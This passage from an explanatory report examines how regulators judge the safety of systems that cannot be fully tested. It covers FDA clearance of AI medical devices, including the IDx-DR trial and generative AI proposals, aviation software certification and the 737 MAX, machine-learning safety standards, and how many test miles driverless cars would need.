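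The devices in a predicate chain can differ even more when AI is involved. Alshahrani cites work by Muehlematter and colleagues showing that many AI devices have predicate chains that lead back to devices without AI.

### The 2011 verdict and the defence

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to review the 510(k) process. The institute found that assessing substantial equivalence "generally does not require evidence of safety or effectiveness". The FDA described the programme as a way of assuring both, but Congress had never designed it for that. The institute concluded that the process could not be turned into a reliable screen for moderate-risk devices, according to its announcement, carried in Medical Xpress as *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011). It wanted the FDA to fund a replacement instead, combining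 review before sale with better monitoring afterwards.

The committee's 13 members were unanimous (Cardiovascular Business, *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report*), but manufacturers attacked the recommendation at once. The National Law Review's *Institute of Medicine Report* (2011) was subtitled "Dead on Arrival". The FDA said it did not want to abolish the process, and 510(k) is still the usual route in late 2026.

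Defenders argue that the institute took the legal test too literally. The 1990 definition already requires a device with new technology to be as safe and effective as its predicate, and the FDA can demand clinical data to prove it, and does. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes an April 2026 letter about radiology software, in which the agency reviewed several years of clearances in one category of computer-aided detection and diagnosis. Many of the applicants had won clearance for such software before, but the agency had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Its reviewers were therefore checking more than whether a device resembled its predicate.

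The defenders also cite recalls, using much the same records as the critics. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA thought involved a risk of serious injury or death, and found that 80 of the devices had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calculated that more than 99.5 percent of 510(k) submissions had never led to a recall of that kind. The 510(k) route accounted for 71 percent of the serious recalls but a far larger share of the devices reviewed, so a device with premarket approval was more likely to end up in a serious recall, though it was also more likely to be keeping someone alive. We cannot tell from recall counts alone how the cleared devices would have fared under a stricter review.

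Another argument for the easier route is that it avoids a problem with the pesticide rules, which kept old chemicals in use by making their replacements face a tougher test. A maker who improves an infusion pump can get the new version to hospitals through 510(k) without first running the trials that a brand-new invention would need. If every improvement needed premarket approval, hospitals would keep their old pumps for longer. This is a good argument for small changes, but it weakens with each intermediate device between the new one and one that was tested on patients.

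### What the evidence for AI devices looks like

Most of the public evidence for AI devices is thin. RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study by Siontis and colleagues of 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices. For 218, almost a quarter, the public documents stated that there had been none. Only 41 of the 505 had prospective studies, in which researchers decide what to measure before they collect the data, and 12 had randomised trials. Zapotoczny and colleagues found registration numbers for clinical trials in 27 of 952 entries, or 2.8 percent. They acknowledge that some companies probably ran trials without listing them.

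None of this shows that the devices are bad. Software that sharpens a CT image can be tested well on old scans, and a randomised trial of it might be a waste of money. The gap in evidence matters more for software that tells a doctor whether a patient has cancer.

Recall figures for AI devices are uncertain. Zapotoczny and colleagues report recalls for 136 of the 952 devices, or 14.3 percent, but their breakdown by age group adds up to at most 80. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, linked 182 recall events to 60 of 950 devices, about 6 percent, and found that roughly 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. One count may include repeated recalls of the same device, and a software recall may mean only that the company sent out a patch. The early timing is more useful, because it suggests that hospitals were discovering faults that a longer or more realistic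 test might have caught.

### IDx-DR: a hard test that a company passed

One AI device faced a much more demanding test. Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. IDx, a company in Iowa, built IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor checks the images first, and the FDA had never before authorised a diagnostic AI that worked this way.

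*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the test. IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. Between January and July 2017, 10 primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's answers. An outside company locked the software and held the results so that IDx could not adjust anything during the trial.

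Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. The investigators decided in advance that, to pass, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. They designed it around a system that would achieve 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity.

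The gap between these numbers determined how many patients the trial needed. The standard formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the floor and p₁ is the expected performance. The 1.96 limits a system that only matches the floor to a 2.5 percent chance of passing, and the 1.04 gives a system that performs as expected an 85 percent chance. With p₀ = 0.75 and p₁ = 0.85, the formula gives 149 people with the disease, matching the trial plan. For specificity, the planned 682 people without the disease correspond to a 90 percent chance of passing, which uses 1.28 instead of 1.04.

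If the floor for sensitivity had been 84 percent, one point below the expected performance, the trial would have needed about 11,900 people with the disease by the same formula. About one in four participants had it, so the practices would have had to screen some 50,000 people. A floor of 100 percent would have been impossible to meet, because no trial, however large, could have proved a sensitivity of 100 percent.

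The investigators could fully analyse 819 participants. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). Both intervals lay above the floors. The investigators also repeated the analysis assuming that the system had been wrong about all 40 participants who had no usable expert grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, but the trial still passed.

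Although the system's estimated sensitivity exceeded the 85 percent goal, as Abràmoff and colleagues write, the confidence interval reaches down to 81.8 percent. The trial therefore proved that sensitivity was above 75 percent and left open whether it was above 85. The system missed 25 people with the disease but caught all 16 who had the most advanced form. An almost identical version had scored 97 percent on a laboratory set of images, and the ten-point drop in ordinary clinics is the best reason for having demanded the trial.

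The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo route. The agency accepted the remaining risk that some patients would get a false all-clear, partly because many of them would otherwise have had no eye exam. The device's trial didn't measure whether fewer people went blind.

The test also affected later products. The FDA attached clinical testing requirements to the new category, so later products could enter through 510(k) but had to bring data. AEYE Health took that route with a rival system, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective trials of it in more than 1,200 patients. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since moved its own software to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation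 of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company ran a new prospective study at eight clinics in 2023, even though the change could pass on paper for a small step from the predicate. A De Novo grant with clear testing requirements can therefore push companies across a whole category to test their products, and it can keep a chain of predicates from drifting as the mesh did.

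### Calling it something else

A company can also avoid FDA regulation by describing its product as something other than a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle and some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The decision-support exclusion applies only if a doctor or nurse can check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it. Congress assumed that a clinician who could see the reasoning would catch the mistakes.

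Whether a product counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker claims. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, the fitness band company, saying that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop replied that it was a wellness feature. On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on wellness products and decision-support software. It now treats some wearables that estimate blood pressure as wellness products, as long as the maker doesn't offer the readings for diagnosing or managing a disease. It also stopped enforcing device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

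The FDA's commissioner said that the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which was unusual for changes this large. The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (Sheppard Mullin, 2026). The new policies count as open revision because the FDA published them, although outsiders had no chance to object before they took effect.

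Whether relabelling is gaming the rules depends on how people use the product. A step counter does little harm if it is wrong. But a band that estimates blood pressure has the same sensor however it is labelled, and someone with hypertension may skip a pill because the reading looks good. In that case, relabelling has kept the product out of review without reducing the risk.

Makers of generative AI have a strong reason to stay outside FDA regulation. In 2024 the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom gave its over-the-counter products a generative feature that offers users wellness advice, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so companies were concentrating on administrative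 work until the agency made its requirements clear.

The FDA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but a study that an expert described to the agency's advisers in November 2025 found that nearly a quarter of people who use large language models had used one for mental health. A company would need the FDA's permission to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not to sell a general-purpose chatbot, even though people may talk to it about their depression.

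### Software that changes after approval

Even a good test covers only the version the company tested. But if every update needed a new submission, makers would put off improvements and perhaps even repairs. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker sets out which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results would be good enough. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that fall within it without a new submission.

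The agency began accepting these plans in individual cases before general rules existed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first ones to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. Few companies use the plans so far. According to IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, 10.2 percent of new AI clearances included one by 2025.

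In October 2025 a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to let companies with one clearance release later products of certain kinds without a 510(k). The company said on Business Wire that the affected categories made up about 15 percent of clearances on the AI list. The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as modest updates, and that the field had few prospective trials.

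The FDA rejected the petition in April 2026 and suggested change control plans instead. It said that clearing one product does not show that a company will develop the next one well. The petition had also argued that radiologists would notice if the software went wrong. The FDA replied that a radiologist looking at a screening mammogram often cannot know whether a suspicious spot is cancer without a biopsy, so a false alarm may go unnoticed. The same reasoning counts against relying on doctors to catch errors in decision-support software, which the agency had made easier to sell three months earlier.

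### Generative AI: too many outputs to test

IDx-DR had three possible outputs: disease, no disease, or image too poor to use. A generative system that answers patients' questions can produce an almost unlimited number of responses, and it may answer the same question differently the next day. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI.

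In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's admission that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A rule that required makers to test every response, or even a representative sample, would be an unverifiable standard. The agency is considering a model based on how the medical profession evaluates and credentials clinicians. Medical students pass examinations, work under supervision and face later checks, but they are not tested on every patient they might meet. Under a similar model, a generative device would go through benchmark tests and then a study of how it performs in clinical use.

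The evidence required would depend on what the device does and how much harm a mistake could cause. An app that explains a medical term would need less evidence than one that changes a dose by itself. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The Institute of Medicine had also called for better monitoring, but in addition to review before sale, not as a trade for accepting more uncertainty in that review.

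This is still far from a rule. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington notes that it does not say how much evidence each level of risk would need. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, asks how many cases a benchmark should contain and what score should count as a pass. IDx and the FDA had to settle both questions before their trial could start. Until somebody settles them for generative devices, even a company with a good product cannot know whether its evidence is sufficient, which helps explain the present paralysis.

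The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed in October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. Clinicians and patient groups who spoke to MedTech Dive wanted more monitoring, and some wanted the FDA to oversee commercial chatbots as well.

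Some devices that use generative AI are reaching patients in the meantime. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA does not enforce its premarket authorisation requirement for devices that selected companies offer within a Medicare payment programme for chronic disease. The pilot has room for about 40 companies and had accepted four by September 2026. *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that two of them, Cadence Solutions and Limbic, use generative AI. Limbic's product is a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

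When choosing them, the FDA considers the risks to patients and whether there is a "reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit", a much lower standard than reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The companies must collect and report data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

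## Safety-critical software: one failure in a billion hours

IDx could test its eye software on 900 people because the software had to beat a sensitivity of only 75 percent. Engineers who write software for flight controls, railway signals and nuclear reactors work to far stricter targets. In an airliner, any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flying hours. A program may well be that reliable, but nobody can run it for long enough to verify this before passengers board. Since the 1980s, aviation regulators have therefore checked how engineers develop the software instead of measuring how often it fails.

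### Where the billion came from

British officials worked out the figure while they were certifying Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the Federal Aviation Administration advises aircraft makers on how to meet its rules, tells the story in an appendix. The officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million hours of flight and that roughly 10 percent of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

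10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 10 percent and the 100 were rough guesses, but the resulting limit is not excessive. Each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if just one of these systems per aircraft failed at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

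The FAA sets looser limits for less severe failures. A "major" failure, which significantly cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, may happen no more than about once in 10 million hours. The billion-hour limit applies to "catastrophic" failures, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is thought to be.

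British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than to meet a fixed rate. They must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than is justified by the safety it would add. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP does not require safeguards that nobody can build. But to judge whether another safeguard is worth its cost, an employer has to know roughly how much risk remains, which is difficult to establish for software.

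Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A plant's owner decides how often an accident would be tolerable, then works out how much of the required risk reduction each safeguard must supply. That share determines the safeguard's safety integrity level, or SIL. The table below lists the levels for functions that run continuously. Its last column gives how long a system must run without failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is no higher than its level allows.

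| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

### Three billion hours

The last column comes from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). When that chance is below 5 percent, a clean run would be a surprise, so a tester who sees one can rule out such a high rate with 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

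λ = 3/n

The calculation is the same as for the tumour tests, with hours in place of animals, and it also determines how many miles a driverless car would have to cover. To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

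In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for shortcuts and found none that worked. They first considered extrapolation, in which testers plot how a program improves as they remove bugs and predict when it will be good enough. Butler and Finelli applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of running, depending on the program. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the rest turn up ever more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

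Faster testing helps only with systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could complete the necessary tests in 16 days if each took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity, so there is little idle time to skip. Computers have since become much faster. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. Their main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the results could be trusted.

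Prior confidence in the software does not make up for too little testing either. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer with no prior opinion, t hours without failure justify only even odds of surviving another t hours. A team that tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million must essentially have believed, before testing began, that the software would run that long.

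### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, running three together might help. Three teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all three and uses the majority answer. Suppose each program errs once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three programs will err on the same run only about 3 times in a trillion. Testers would then only need to measure each program's error rate, and could calculate the much lower combined rate from it.

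Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the errors are independent. They gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the specification for a simple anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Working separately, the students produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been tested several million times.

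Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could be zero.

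Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misdescribed their work. The experiment had limits, most of which the original paper acknowledged. It covered one problem, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

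That is enough to rule out the shortcut, because without independence testers have to measure how often the versions fail together, which is the original problem again. Butler and Finelli gave an example in which a team could test for 100 years, see no joint failure, and still underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the idea has become popular again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write. Lower cost doesn't make the errors independent, and versions written by the same model may well share more of them.

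### A graded process in place of a rate

The aviation industry had given up on a measured failure rate for software before most of this research appeared. DO-178A, the 1985 edition of its software guidelines, explained that the committee had tried to develop numerical limits for software errors. The committee set none because it judged, in a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, that no existing way of estimating them was trustworthy enough for certification.

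The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and requires evidence about how the software was built and checked. Engineers rate the worst effect a software error could have, and that rating sets the software's level from A to E. Level A, for catastrophic effects, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Level D, for minor effects, has 26 objectives. Tests at Level C must run every statement in the program, and tests at Level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "if the wheels are down and the speed is low", testers have to vary the wheels and the speed separately. IEC 61508 works in much the same way, recommending more and stricter techniques as the SIL rises.

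A team that completes all 71 objectives will have found many errors, but it cannot use that work to calculate the software's failures per hour. The billion-hour figure still applies to hardware, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Engineers normally leave out software errors when they calculate an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure.

Regulators knew they were certifying software they could not fully verify. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting this about the Airbus A320, the first airliner to depend so heavily on digital flight controls.

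### Sensible proxy or redefinition

Defenders of the process standards say a number nobody can check is worse than none. Some experts whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think demanding failure rates for design errors wastes money and tempts engineers to deceive themselves. Ladkin (2005), writing about failure rates too low to demonstrate, thought it best "simply to give them up". On this view, careful development removes errors, and the regulator should make sure developers take that care. The FAA also points out that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because they have too many states to test or even list.

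The critics reply that nobody has established how much the process achieves. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the official position as requiring a very low failure rate and then, since no one could prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method". Some readers called that a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini supported their criticism with a calculation about track records. If a development method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all n of its past projects, and there is no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, or 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance that the next system falls short is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and few methods have even ten documented successes.

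In 2011 they found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about a system's reliability. They also rejected the use of their argument to defend the status quo. In their view, if the evidence supports only limited confidence, regulators should either openly accept the risk or keep the system out of service.

DO-178A openly dropped the numerical requirement for software and gave the reason in print. The SILs come closer to quiet redefinition. Each level is defined by a failure rate, but a supplier can often earn the label for software by following the recommended techniques. A buyer who reads "SIL 4" may reasonably think that somebody has shown less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

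Process standards can also discourage measurement where it is feasible. Ashmore, of Britain's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is a serious gap under ALARP, because following a standard does not by itself fulfil the employer's duty.

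Another option is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would show that a shutdown program is this reliable, which is a long but feasible test. If the reactor needs more protection, the designer adds a separate safeguard that does not depend on the same program. This approach is harder to apply to an airliner's flight controls, because they must work throughout the flight and cannot shut the aircraft down.

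### What the airline record shows

Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that, unless design and verification changed greatly, "major disasters are almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Over the following decades fatal airline accidents became much rarer, even as aircraft came to rely on far more software. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because experience in service shows that the resulting safety is acceptable.

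This record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works. But the arrangement also includes backup systems, fail-safe design, trained pilots and the investigation of every crash, so we can't tell from the record how much the software process contributed. The record also doesn't confirm that the software meets the target of one failure in a billion hours. If one type of aircraft had flown 300 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 100 million hours, ten times the target. The software would also have changed many times during those hours. A good record for older aircraft is even weaker evidence about a new function that no airline has yet flown.

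### The 737 MAX: a rating that decided the proof

Functions with a lower hazard rating require less proof of safety. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

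Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, explains that this rating assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement, so its test pilots did not face the warnings that the fault would cause. When the sensor failed on real flights, the control column shook and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

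The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traced the assumption that airline pilots would respond correctly to a fault within four seconds to guidance for test flights. Under that guidance, test pilots wait a few seconds before reacting to a fault, and manufacturers had turned this into a prediction about airline pilots. In four seconds, MCAS would move the tail only a little over one degree. The panel found no studies that supported the guidance, and several in which pilots took far longer. The House Transportation Committee separately highlighted a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

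A "catastrophic" rating would have changed the design of MCAS. The billion-hour requirement would have applied, but the rule against single failures mattered more. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, so one bad sensor could set it off. An engineer could easily see this from a wiring diagram, but the rule did not apply at the lower rating.

For an MCAS failure that Boeing rated "hazardous", the required rate was 1 in 10 million. The safety analysis met this requirement by multiplying the system's failure rate by 1 in 1,000, a figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was therefore enough for the system itself. The panel said that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard industry practice.

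Boeing's own staff approved much of this work on the FAA's behalf. The company's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of 45. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated that review. Boeing submitted its hazard analysis too late for the agency to influence the design. The panel believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

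This had the same effect as gaming the standard, but neither the NTSB nor the panel showed that anyone chose the rating to avoid the work, and the NTSB noted that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but the deception concerned how much training airline crews would need.

The FAA (2021) put reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. The panel also wanted the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard that relies on pilots to correct it, in case some are potentially catastrophic.

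### Machine learning

Neural networks are hard to fit into these standards because they weaken the process evidence too. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each part of a program back to a written requirement. A network that finds runways in camera images has learned from examples, and nobody can write down in full what a runway looks like. Test coverage also stops being useful evidence, because processing a single image may run every line of the network's code while showing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

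The testing limit is also a more serious problem for image-recognition networks. A network that examines ten images a second would have to make a dangerous error on fewer than about 3 in 100 trillion images to stay below one such error in a billion hours. Developers usually measure image-recognition error rates in percent or fractions of a percent. Most errors are harmless, and a system can compare many images before it acts, but the gap is still enormous.

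The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions artificial intelligence, except to recommend against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, was the international standards bodies' first general attempt to fill the gap. It sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I components under existing safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for Class II, but other methods can supply the missing evidence. No known methods can do so for Class III. The report also distinguishes between uses, so a network that makes safety decisions needs more scrutiny than one that only helps engineers design the system.

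Class III consists of systems that cannot be proved safe with present techniques, an unusual admission for a standards document. The document is a technical report, so it offers only advice, and no company can claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the advice into requirements. Carmakers have had their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It covers models that stop learning before they enter service and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal guidance based on this work.

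For now, engineers often put a simple conventional program around the network and rely on that program for safety. Littlewood and Strigini recommended independent monitors of this kind for complex software in 1993. The method works when danger is easy to recognise. For example, a monitor can detect that a drone has left its permitted area and override the network to make it land. A monitor that detects when a camera system has missed a pedestrian is much harder to build, because it would need its own reliable way of detecting pedestrians.

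## Driverless cars: no crashes, or fewer than human drivers

Even a good driverless car will sometimes hit someone. A rule that allowed no crashes would keep every driverless car off the road and leave the driving to humans, whose crashes kill about 39,000 Americans a year. Britain and the United Nations body that drafts international vehicle rules have instead chosen a standard that compares driverless cars with human drivers. The standard is achievable, but it is hard to verify that a car meets it before the car is in use.

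### Britain: careful and competent

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June 2026, sets out the British government's draft principles. It proposes a safety standard "equivalent" to that of careful and competent human drivers, and calls it unrealistic to expect zero collisions. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one, and because extra British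 requirements would delay cars that might save lives. The draft UN regulation uses almost the same wording and, if countries adopt it, should take effect in early 2027.

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department refused because Britain has no large driverless fleet, so trials would produce too little data to show whether a car had met the target. Its ten draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, which examiners can test much as they test learner drivers. The department assumes that a car that behaves like a careful driver will be as safe as one, although it warns that driverless cars may bring different risks. As with aircraft software, the regulator would infer the accident rate from what it can observe. It would then review the fleet's record every year.

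The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full system should be running in the second half of 2027.

### California: the company certifies

California issues three main permits for autonomous vehicles: one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without one, and one for deployment. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports 30 holders of the first, 6 of the second and 3 of the third in June 2025. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

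When driverless taxis spread through San Francisco in 2023, the rules in force did not require a comparison with human drivers. To get a deployment permit, a company had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend the permit if it found the vehicles unsafe or the company's information false. The gate was therefore easy to pass, and its value depended on companies telling the truth.

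### How many miles would prove it

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, with miles in place of hours, the cars would need 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

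That is the minimum, for cars that never kill anyone. If the cars do have some fatal crashes, testers have to show that their rate is lower than the human one, and the required distance depends on how much lower it is:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]²

H is the human rate and λ is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 sets an 80 percent chance of showing that a safer car is in fact safer. The table shows the miles needed for different outcomes.

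| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Safer than people, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

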